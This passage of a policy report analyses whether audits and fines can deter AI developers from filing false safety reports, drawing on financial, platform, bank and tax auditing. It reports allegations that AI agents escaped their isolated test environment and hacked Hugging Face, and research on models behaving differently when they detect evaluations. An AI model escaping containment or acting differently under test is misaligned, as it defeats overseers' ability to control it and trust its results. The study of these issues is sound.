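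The Big Four's combined rate has changed a great deal in six years, according to *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025) and *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026).

| Year of inspection | Share of inspected Big Four audits with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
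| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Smaller firms do worse. In 2025, the rates were 34 percent at BDO and 33 percent at Grant Thornton, the other two firms in global networks. In 2024, inspectors found problems in about half of the audits they reviewed at eight mid-sized firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025).

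The drop to 8 percent has prompted an argument over whether the audits or the inspections changed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes that the rate would have been 14 to 17 percent if the earlier trend had continued. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 percent in 2023 to 5 percent in 2025. The article puts the odds that the Big Four's improvement in the last year was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. Its author calculated this figure with an AI model and then checked it.

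That calculation only rules out bad luck in a random draw, and inspectors choose most of the audits based on risk. The rate could fall because inspectors chose easier audits, examined different areas or judged the same work more leniently. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* warns that results may not be representative of a firm's audits or comparable from year to year. The centre represents the audit profession, which benefits when people take bad results less seriously, but the warning applies equally to good results.

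The board was also under political pressure. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, has since replaced all but one of its members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* described the board as "mostly reconstituted" by August 2026, when it published the results.

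An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that the new board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. Its evidence is that the board dated its reports on the Big Four firms the same day in 2025 but spread them over two months in 2026. Firms may challenge a draft report before the board issues it, and may then ask the SEC to review the findings. Both steps are confidential, so the public can't tell whether anyone removed a finding, and the article admits that its theory is speculative.

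The firms may well have improved, since their results had also got better the year before. Inspectors still found serious deficiencies in a third of the audits at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they had not become lenient with everyone. This doesn't rule out special treatment for the Big Four, which have more political influence.

The board could help settle such arguments by reporting the results for its randomly selected audits separately, because those results would not depend on which audits seemed risky that year. But they would be imprecise. If 40 of the 256 Big Four audits were chosen at random and a fifth of those were deficient, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, so even a fall from 20 to 8 percent might be chance. An AI regulator that drew claims at random from six safety reports would have the same problem unless it drew a few hundred claims or pooled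 several years of results.

There is better evidence that the threat of inspection changes how auditors work. In a 2016 study of foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors whose governments allowed PCAOB inspections with auditors whose governments blocked them. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. The countries that blocked inspections may have differed in other ways, but more careful auditors would make more of these unwelcome reports.

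### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service meets duties such as giving users reasons for removing their posts, keeping a public archive of advertisements, and assessing the risks it poses to elections or children. Illinois's AI law uses much the same arrangement, in which the company hires the auditor and writes some of the documents the auditor reviews.

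The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/436 requires auditors to reach a reasonable level of assurance about each of a platform's duties. They must also analyse their risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. They divide this risk much as financial auditors do, into the risk that the platform breaks a rule, the risk that its controls miss the violation, and the risk that the auditor misses it too.

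The regulation requires representative samples but sets no minimum size. Auditors must account for changes to the service during the year, algorithms that show different things to different users, and groups such as minors. A simple random sample can easily miss a small group. Suppose a platform handles complaints well in English but badly in Maltese, and one complaint in 200 is in Maltese. A random sample of 60 complaints would have a 74 percent chance of including none in Maltese, so the auditor would need to sample Maltese complaints separately. AI safety filters raise the same problem, because a filter may work well in English but fail in a language few users write in.

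The first audits covered 19 services, and the companies published the reports in late 2024. Most of the overall opinions were negative, but the regulation requires a negative opinion if a platform fails even one duty. A platform with 50 duties and an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each would have a 92 percent chance of failing at least one. The conclusions on individual duties are therefore more useful than the overall opinions.

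Critics found several weaknesses in the first round of audits. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so their reports left out some of the matters on which the public most needed an independent view. Vague duties, such as reducing risks to public debate, had no accepted standards. The regulation requires platforms to give auditors the benchmarks by which the platforms judge their own compliance, and auditors often relied on these. A platform with a lenient benchmark could then pass more easily than one with a strict benchmark.

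Before the law passed, the Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that platforms might gain influence over their auditors because so few platforms would be hiring them. Large accounting firms carried out most of the first audits, and many of them sell other services to technology companies. To protect auditors' independence, the Act bars firms from auditing a platform if they recently sold it other services related to the audit, forbids fees that depend on the result, and limits how many years in a row a firm may audit the same platform.

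It is too early to say whether the audits have made platforms' statements more truthful. Auditors found enough faults to show that they did not accept whatever the platforms told them. But nobody knows how many faults they missed, because no second examiner has rechecked a sample of their work.

### Examiners inside the largest banks

American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. AI developers that have promised to admit embedded evaluators would partly copy this approach. The bank examiners come from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. They read internal reports, question managers, and review loans and trading positions. They generally choose what to examine based on risk, and their ratings of the banks are confidential.

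An examiner who works beside the same bankers for years may come to see things as they do, or may hope for a job at the bank. Regulators move examiners between banks to limit this. Federal law also prevents senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the government.

Some evidence supports the worry. In 2009, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision, and he reported that examiners deferred too much to the banks. Carmen Segarra, an examiner the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs and dismissed in 2012, secretly recorded meetings in which colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed rejected her allegations. Both cases come from one institution, and neither shows how examiners would have behaved if they had worked elsewhere.

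Examiners can also miss important problems even when they are always on site. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its London office, although dozens of examiners were stationed at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld information about the trades from its regulator, and that the regulator had overlooked warning signs.

Larger studies have found more favourable results. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser of the New York Fed compared the biggest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more of supervisors' time, with similar banks in other districts that receive less. The banks that received more attention made less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. Close attention therefore seems to do some good on average, though the study doesn't separate the effect of having supervisors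 work inside the bank from that of spending more hours on it.

A study of Italian banks by Andrea Passalacqua and colleagues bears more directly on truthful reporting. It relied on the fact that the central bank chose which banks to inspect partly at random. After an inspection, banks reclassified more of their loans as bad, so they had presumably been describing some of those loans too favourably. But the inspectors were visitors from outside, so the study doesn't measure the effect of examiners who stay at a bank.

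The best test of leniency comes from smaller American banks, which state and federal examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that federal examiners lowered the ratings of the same banks about twice as often as state examiners did. They found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. The difference was related to how much weight examiners gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to the examiners' resources. Examiners can therefore be lenient without wanting anything from a company, and the usual rules on conflicts of interest would not prevent this.

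### Features the four share

In all four cases, size largely determines which firms receive the closest scrutiny. The IRS counts points, the PCAOB counts clients, the EU counts users, and bank regulators look mainly at assets. A firm can't leave the closely watched group by filing reassuring reports. American AI laws already define large developers by computing power and revenue, so an AI regulator could begin yearly audits without first deciding which companies seemed suspicious.

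In all four, examiners choose what to check inside the firms mainly by judgement and risk, although the PCAOB picks some of its cases at random and the Delegated Regulation requires representative samples. Examiners have good reason to start with the largest loan or the most doubtful tax claim, but their findings then don't measure how common faults are in the rest of the firm's records.

All four also depend heavily on the firm's own records, although examiners have a legal right to see them. Each is usually judged by what its own examiners find: extra tax, deficient audits, failed duties or low ratings. If these findings decline, the firms may have improved, or the examiners may have become less demanding. All the large audit firms, online platforms and banks are examined, so there is no unexamined group to compare them with. The IRS leaves most of the largest corporations' returns unaudited,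 but it selects returns to audit for their apparent risk, so the audited and unaudited groups differ.

An AI regulator could borrow the fixed rotation used for small American banks. Two teams would take turns examining each developer, on a schedule set years ahead, and the regulator would compare how many false or misleading claims each team found. With six developers, the regulator would need several years to detect a difference between the teams unless it was large. It could learn faster by having the second team recheck a random sample of the claims the first had accepted, without seeing the first team's conclusions.

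## Are the fines in AI laws large enough for random audits to deter?

A random audit deters a false safety report only if the developer expects to lose more from being caught than it would gain from the lie. The three American state laws cap their fines at $1 million or $3 million per violation, too little to deter a large developer even if a regulator audits every report. The EU could fine a developer with $65 billion in revenue almost $2 billion. That could be enough, but only if the European Commission imposes fines near the maximum and its examiners find a sizable share of the falsehoods.

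### The maximum fines

The table shows the most a developer can be fined for false or missing safety information. Its sources are AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* and the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| Law | First violation | Each later violation | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | Attorney General, in court |
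| New York RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million | Attorney General, in court |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | Attorney General, in court |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | European Commission |

The state offices that receive safety reports cannot impose these fines themselves. Illinois' emergency management agency can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly disclosure statement or to correct false information in it, but the statement covers the company's owners and addresses, not its models. The European Commission can itself fine a developer after hearing the developer's side. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

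When New York amended its AI law, it cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that the governor pushed for lower penalties, and calls the resulting stakes "modest".

None of the state laws' penalty sections defines what counts as one violation. Suppose a developer leaves three dangerous test runs out of its transparency report and falsely claims to have followed its framework. An attorney general might count one violation or three (an incomplete document, a false statement and a breach of the framework). Three violations would cost up to $3 million in California, and up to $7 million in New York or Illinois if a court treated the second and third as later violations. A neighbouring California law on labelling AI-generated content, *Cal. Bus.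 & Prof. Code § 22757.4*, counts each day as a separate violation. SB 53 has no such clause, so a court might conclude that the legislature did not want daily fines.

How violations are counted also affects whether a developer that has skipped a safety step confesses. If New York treated a lie about the step as a later violation, the developer would pay $1 million if it confessed and $4 million in total if it was caught lying. Lying would then cost less on average only if the chance of being caught was below 25 percent, compared with 50 percent when the fines for the skipped step and the lie are equal.

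### Enforcement so far

As of mid-November 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined anyone under these laws. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disagreed, saying the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Commission sent its first binding information requests in August, the month its enforcement powers began. It can fine a developer that ignores one or supplies misleading information.

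The largest case so far does not seek fines under SB 53. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

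California brought its two claims under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court orders and the surrender of profits, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). SB 53 provides a larger fine per violation, but its penalty section does not mention court orders or profits, which may explain why the state chose the other laws. SB 53 may also fit the facts poorly, because most of its categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

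The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. If that is true, even an attorney general with subpoena powers can struggle to get the records an examiner would need. The EU's threat is stronger because a developer that refuses access to its model risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the rules. California's enforcement staff may improve, as the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

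### How often would a regulator have to audit?

A developer with revenue of $65 billion a year would need about eight minutes of revenue to pay a $1 million fine, and about 11 days of revenue to pay the EU maximum of $1.95 billion.

Suppose a developer's new model has crossed a danger threshold, and an honest report would delay the launch by two weeks while engineers add safeguards. The developer's revenue over two weeks is about $2.5 billion, but it would lose much less than that because customers would keep paying for its older models. If the new model would raise revenue by 20 percent, and half of the extra revenue would be profit, a false report that avoids the delay is worth about $250 million. Both percentages are guesses.

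The calculation assumes that the developer cares only about the average outcome, that the lie counts as one violation, and that only an audit could expose it. It also assumes that a developer caught lying always pays the maximum fine but keeps its gain. The fine deters the lie if the chance of an audit, times the chance that the audit exposes the lie, times the fine, is at least $250 million.

Under the state laws, no audit probability is high enough to deter the developer. Even if the regulator audited every report and caught every lie, the developer would pay only $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat, and keep the $250 million gain. For the fines to match that gain, the attorney general would have to prove 250 violations in California, or 84 in New York or Illinois. New York's original $30 million fine for repeat violations would also have been far too small.

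Confiscating the gain would not be enough by itself to deter lying. The developer would risk only $1 million by lying, so it would still be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was at least 99.6 percent. An audit that exposed the lie before launch would keep a dangerous model off the market, but the developer would again have risked only $1 million, so the audit would do little to discourage the next attempt.

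Smaller companies gain less from an early launch. Under the same assumptions, a $1 million fine could match the gain only for a developer with revenue below about $260 million a year. But the state fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. SB 53 also forbids smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but sets no fine for them.

The next table gives the audit probability at which the EU's maximum fine would deter the same lie.

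| Detection probability | Revenue steady since last year | Revenue tripled since last year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 38% |
| 80% | 16% | 48% |
| 50% | 26% | 77% |
| 20% | 64% | Impossible |
| 10% | Impossible | Impossible |

The figures for steady revenue apply to any developer with turnover above €500 million, because the gain and the fine both rise in proportion to revenue. Fast growth makes the fine smaller relative to current revenue, because Article 101 uses turnover from the preceding financial year. If revenue has tripled since then, the maximum is $650 million instead of the $1.95 billion it would be on current revenue.

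Fines are a relatively heavier threat to companies with large businesses outside AI. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, reads the 3 percent as applying to the turnover of the whole corporate group. For a company such as Google, that would include its advertising revenue, most of which does not depend on when it launches a model.

The weakest assumption is that the Commission would impose the maximum fine. In April 2025, it fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. That was less than 0.2 percent of Apple's turnover. The same share of $65 billion would be under $100 million, too little to deter the lie at any audit probability. If the Commission imposed a quarter of the AI Act's maximum, even auditing every report would not quite deter the lie if each audit had a 50 percent chance of detecting it.

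If the new model raised revenue by 50 percent instead of 20, avoiding the delay would be worth about $620 million rather than $250 million. The required audit probability would then rise from 26 to 64 percent, assuming steady revenue, maximum fines and a detection probability of 50 percent.

A regulator of a few developers can afford to audit all of them, so the main obstacles to deterrence are small fines and audits that miss lies. If yearly audits caught half of the lies, a fine of about 0.8 percent of annual revenue would deter the $250 million lie. A state that replaced its fixed cap with a cap of 2 percent of revenue would have some margin for error, as long as it used current revenue and courts were willing to impose most of the maximum fine.

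### Sanctions other than fines

An order to withdraw a model can cost a developer far more than a fine. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. If the developer in the example gained two weeks by lying, losing the new model for four weeks would cost it about $500 million. The threat of a four-week withdrawal would deter the lie if the chance of being caught was at least 50 percent, and a ten-week withdrawal would deter it if the chance was at least 20 percent. The regulator would need to know how much time the lie had saved, but not how much money the early launch was worth.

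However, a withdrawal also harms customers who have built products on the model, so officials may hesitate to order one. It is also a much weaker penalty if the regulator discovers the lie a year later, when the developer has replaced the model. The three state penalty sections provide only for fines. New York's original text, in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), also let the attorney general seek court orders, but the amended section does not mention them. Attorneys general can still seek them under older laws, as California is doing.

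Penalties under those laws can be large even when the amount per violation is small. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial court had counted each misleading communication as a separate violation and imposed $1,250 for each. At $2,500 per violation, California would have to prove 50,000 violations by each of the two named OpenAI defendants to reach $250 million. That many violations is plausible for a statement repeated to many customers, but not for one false number in a confidential report to a state office.

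People harmed by an AI model may also sue its developer. According to Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits for violations of their AI laws, while California's SB 53 has no such express bar and lets certain employees sue over retaliation. SB 53 and the Illinois law leave other legal remedies in place. But private lawsuits usually require someone who can show harm, and a false safety report may not harm anyone for years.

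Executives could face criminal charges in some cases. Under US federal law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. Developers send the reports required by state AI laws to state offices, so the federal law would usually apply only if a developer repeated the lie to the federal government. A false statement that deceives investors can also be securities fraud, even if the company is not publicly traded. In either case, prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant acted deliberately, which is difficult when a faulty script could also explain the missing test runs.

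### Are the other sanctions already enough?

The best argument that the fines are enough is that a developer caught lying could also lose customers and investors. If audits caught half of such lies, a loss of $500 million would deter the developer. It would lose about that much if customers withdrew 1.5 percent of its revenue for a year, assuming that half of the lost revenue would have been profit. The difference between a $1 million fine and a $10 million fine hardly matters by comparison. A court finding that carries a $1 million fine could deter mainly through publicity. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* also mentions lost goodwill as a risk, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls $1 million a "high ceiling" that will probably encourage compliance.

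Research on accounting fraud supports this argument. In a 2008 study of 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts, Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated that damage to reputation cost the companies about 7.5 times as much as all the legal penalties. In a companion study, they found that 93 percent of the managers whom regulators held responsible lost their jobs and 28 percent faced criminal charges.

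But in a 2005 study of companies that broke environmental laws, Karpoff and two other colleagues had found that the companies' market value fell by about as much as their legal costs, so damage to reputation added little. A likely explanation is that accounting fraud hurts the investors a company depends on, while pollution mainly hurts strangers. A false claim about how well a chatbot protects customer data resembles accounting fraud, but one about its ability to help make a biological weapon is closer to pollution, because the likely victims are members of the public and the chatbot would serve most paying customers just as well.

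Customers and investors also can't react to a false report unless they learn about it. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from its public records law, so people outside the government may never hear that one was false. Honestly reporting bad news can drive customers away too. If admitting that a model crossed a danger threshold would cost a company $400 million in lost business, and getting caught lying about it would cost $500 million, the company risks losing only $100 million more by lying, and it might avoid the loss altogether.

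None of the four laws sets a personal fine for making a false safety report, so an executive who approves one mainly risks her job. Suppose she expects a $1 million bonus for launching on time and would lose a job worth $5 million to her if exposed. The risk of losing the job deters her only if the chance of exposure is at least 20 percent and she doesn't plan to leave soon anyway. If a law required a named executive to certify the report and set a personal penalty for knowingly certifying a false one, she could be penalized even after she left.

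The other sanctions probably deter outright lies that many employees know about and that would cause a scandal. They do much less to deter selective reporting about risks to strangers, especially in documents the public never sees. Larger fines are most needed for those reports, and random audits are most useful there, because customers and journalists cannot check the claims themselves.

### Large fines and honest mistakes

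The American laws exempt reasonable mistakes made in good faith. The EU can fine a developer for negligently supplying incorrect information, so a careless mistake could in principle bring a fine of 3 percent of turnover. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of a violation and keep the fine proportionate, so it is very unlikely to impose the maximum for a typing error. But a cautious legal department might plan for a harsher decision.

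Suppose an honest developer's report contains 60 claims, each with a 1 percent chance of a careless error, and examiners check them all and notice half of the errors. The examiners would have a 26 percent chance of finding at least one error. If finding one led to a fine of $1.95 billion, the honest developer would face an expected penalty of about $500 million per report, twice what the dishonest developer hoped to gain. It could reduce that expected penalty by more than $300 million by cutting the report to 20 claims.

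Fear of a large fine can also discourage corrections. A developer that finds a mistake a month after filing has to choose between admitting it and hoping that no examiner selects that claim. SB 53 allows developers to amend an incident report when they learn more, but does not guarantee that a correction will spare them a fine. The US Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, generally waives the fine when an airline promptly discloses an inadvertent violation, before the agency learns of it, and fixes the cause. An AI regulator could do the same for errors that a developer corrects before the regulator draws its audit sample. It could reserve fines of several percent of revenue for developers that invent results, alter records or refuse to hand them over.

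Dishonest developers would naturally describe their lies as mistakes. A random sample lets the regulator test that excuse, because careless errors should sometimes make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose examiners found eight errors. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all eight would make the model look safer is 1 in 256. Such a result would be a good reason to examine the rest of the report, though it would not prove deceit, since honest staff tend to recheck results they dislike and accept the ones they hoped for.

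## What would random audits miss even with large samples?

A regulator could examine every claim in a safety report and every listed record behind it, and still accept a false report. The developer may have left records off the list, or the examiners may not recognise a false claim. An accurate test result can also mislead readers about how dangerous a model is, and some companies may stay just small enough to avoid being audited.

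Nonsampling risk remains however many items an auditor checks. According to the PCAOB's AS 2315, good planning and supervision can make it negligible, but research on corporate fraud gives reason for doubt. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) studied former clients of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which came under closer scrutiny after the firm collapsed in 2002. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3 percent of those clients were found to have committed fraud, compared with 1 percent of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, at most a third of it normally comes to light. The study's actual estimate was also one third, even though independent auditors check the accounts of every large listed company.

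### Records missing from the list

Suppose a developer ran 400 tests on a new model but listed only 380 in its register, and the model crossed a danger threshold in several of the missing 20. An examiner who checked all 380 listed tests would find nothing wrong.

Financial auditors have the same problem with debts that a company hasn't recorded. Under AS 2315, they should draw their sample from a source that includes the omitted items. They can look for unrecorded debts by sampling payments made after the end of the year, since some may settle bills that belonged in the earlier accounts. They can also look for unrecorded sales by sampling shipping documents.

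An examiner at an AI developer could start with the log of the software that assigns jobs to the company's computers. If that log shows all 400 tests, she can draw 59 at random and look for each one in the register. If 20 tests are missing from the register, she has a 96 percent chance of drawing at least one of them. If the log and the register use the same labels, a computer can compare them in full.

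Storage and access records could reveal models that the developer uses internally but hasn't listed, because a model's weights take up a lot of storage and staff need permission to use them. To find unlogged incidents, the examiner could look through security alerts, engineers' repair tickets and records of AI agents that someone shut down early.

The developer keeps all of these records, so if it were determined to deceive the regulator, it could run a test under a false name or delete the log entry. The regulator therefore also needs sources the developer doesn't control.

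A cloud provider's billing records could expose an unlisted model more easily than an unlisted test. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, which the records would probably reveal. A test of 200 questions might take only a few minutes on chips that are already serving customers, and wouldn't stand out on any bill. Cloud records wouldn't help with developers that own their data centres. For those, the regulator would have to rely on cruder evidence, such as chip purchases and electricity bills.

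Outside evaluators keep files on the tests they ran and the results they sent to the developer. Brundage and colleagues observe that system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and say little about their methods. Some evaluators, including METR and the security company Irregular, have published further details. A regulator with the necessary powers could ask evaluators for a full list of their tests and compare it with the developer's report. The comparison would not cover tests that only the developer's staff ran.

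Those staff are the third source. Suppose five people on a 50-person testing team know about a hidden test, and the regulator interviews 20 of the 50 at random. It has a 93 percent chance of interviewing at least one of the five. If each of the five has a 30 percent chance of admitting it when interviewed, the regulator's chance of learning about the test falls to 48 percent. That is still much better than checking every test on the register, which would give it no chance of finding the hidden one.

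Preventing omissions is easier than finding them later. The regulator could require the developer's software to give every dangerous-capability test a serial number before the test starts and send that number to the regulator immediately. A missing result would then leave a visible gap, as a missing numbered invoice does. A developer could still run a test outside the system, but more people would have to keep it secret.

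Auditors can't tell what happened from a gap in the records. The discussion questions in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) include who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information, and whether such a gap should ever count as a violation. For safety reports, the answer should depend on whether the developer had a duty to keep the record. If the developer's framework requires a committee to approve each release but the developer has no minutes, the regulator can reasonably treat the approval as unproven.

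An auditor can treat a claim as unproven without treating it as a lie. Under AS 2315, an auditor who can't examine an item first considers whether counting it as wrong would change her conclusion. If it would, she looks for other evidence. She also considers whether the reason the item is unavailable casts doubt on the managers' honesty. A regulator could follow the same steps, and impose fines on developers that destroyed records or never kept the ones the law required.

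Unreported incidents are harder to detect because nobody knows how many incidents to expect. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a public collection of failures by AI agents, cautions against using it to calculate failure rates or rank companies, because public disclosures don't show how much people used each system. Developers could report usage to the regulator. Suppose other developers report one incident for every 20,000 hours of agent use, and one developer reports none in 100,000 hours. At the others' rate, it would have five on average, and the chance of having none would be under 1 percent, assuming that incidents happen independently. The developer may have better safeguards, so the result would justify searching its logs but not fining it.

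A self-reported list is weak evidence that nothing has been left out. A state audit found that New York City, for example, relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). A city spokesperson pointed out that the latest annual list documented a record number of tools. That increase could reflect better reporting, but it doesn't show how many tools are still missing.

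### False claims that examiners don't recognise

Examiners can have the right documents and still miss what is wrong with them, as another New York audit shows. Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor to test the tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective".

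According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 problems when they reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies, in which the city agency had found only one.

The two numbers aren't strictly comparable. The 17 are potential violations, which the companies might be able to explain. Some companies may also account for more than one. If all 17 were real and included the one the agency found, the agency's detection probability was about 6 percent.

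Reviewing more companies would not have raised that figure. If its examiners caught 6 percent of falsehoods, an AI regulator that audited every safety report would still need a fine of about $850 million to deter a developer that keeps a $50 million gain from lying. In the earlier example, where examiners found half of the falsehoods, a fine of $100 million was enough.

Part of the problem was easy to fix. DLA Piper reports that the city's staff did not use the agency's enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and plans to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. An AI regulator should do this from the start, because an examiner will learn more by sending her own requests to a safety filter than by only reading the policy that describes it.

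The regulator also needs to know how often its examiners catch errors, which it can test by giving them practice reports with planted errors. If they find 12 of 20, their detection probability for errors of that kind is about 60 percent, though a developer with $50 million at stake may hide its lies better than a trainer would.

For real reports, two teams can examine the same claims separately. Suppose the first team finds 12 false claims, the second finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 12, so it probably found about half of all the false claims. If its ten are about half, there are about 20 in total. The teams found 16 between them, so they probably missed about four.

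Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. Unlike the IRS's detection controlled estimation, the method doesn't need dozens of examiners, but its estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. The estimate will also be too low if some false claims are hard for anyone to recognise, because both teams will miss the same ones.

### Accurate results that mislead

Even a perfect examiner can only check whether a test produced the reported result. A developer might report that its model answered 12 of 200 questions correctly, where 40 or more would count as dangerous, after giving the model one attempt at each question. With ten attempts per question and a search tool, the same model might have answered 45 correctly. Regrading all 200 answers would confirm the score of 12, and repeating the test under the same conditions probably would too. Whether the report is misleading depends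 on how hard a tester should try to draw out dangerous abilities, and there is no generally accepted standard for that.

An accurate average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a filter blocks 940 of 950 dangerous requests about ordinary crime, but only 30 of 50 about chemical weapons. The developer can truthfully report that it blocks 97 percent of dangerous requests, although it lets through 40 percent of those about chemical weapons, which matter most. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* includes a similar exercise in which a buyer must decide what to ask about a safety detector with a single pooled score. A regulator can avoid this by requiring separate results for each kind of danger.

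Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring it whose authors include British government researchers, describes two kinds of error. A model may look safer than it is if it behaves well because it detects a test, or more dangerous than it is if it behaves badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

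There is good evidence that models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models as they processed prompts of both kinds. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier identified the test more than 70 percent of the time for every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Evidence that models can detect a test doesn't prove that detecting it changes their safety behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, investigates these two questions separately, along with whether apparent awareness is only a reaction to the format of test questions. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

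For models already in use, the best available check is to compare test results with a random sample of real conversations. If a model refused 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing but only 90 percent of similar requests from customers, the tests overstated its safety, whatever the cause. A random sample of 200 such customer requests would estimate the 90 percent rate to within about four percentage points. The examiners would need to protect customers' privacy, and a sample of this size would probably miss very rare behaviour.

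This comparison comes too late to check a model before its release. At that stage, the regulator can require developers to set the conditions of each important test in advance, including the number of attempts, the tools and the time testers will spend. Developers should also state what result would show their claim to be wrong. Setting the conditions in advance would stop a developer from choosing the most flattering version of a test after seeing the results, though it would not settle how much testing is enough.

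### Companies that stay below the threshold

A company outside the audited group won't appear in any sample, and evidence from taxation suggests that some companies will work hard to stay outside. In tax years 2002 and 2003, the IRS audit rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for corporations with just over $10 million in assets than for those with just under $10 million. In 2004 and 2005, the difference grew to 13.7 points.

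DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025), in *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*, found that unusually many corporations reported assets just below $10 million. Corporations near that threshold had reduced their reported assets by about $500,000, or 5 percent.

In 2004, the IRS also began requiring a detailed new form from corporations above the same threshold, so some might have stayed below it to avoid the paperwork. But the clustering disappeared in 2009 and 2010, when the difference in audit rates was small and the form was still compulsory. The IRS seldom audits S corporations, whose shareholders pay the tax on their profits. These corporations had to start filing the form in 2006 and showed no clear clustering that year or the next. They did show some in 2008 and 2009, so the form may have had a small effect.

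The researchers estimate that crossing the threshold raised a corporation's expected costs by only about $5,700, including extra tax and the time spent dealing with auditors. Corporations just below the threshold did not pay lower effective tax rates than those above it, so they don't seem to have been hiding more. They probably held fewer assets rather than lying about them, though the evidence is only suggestive.

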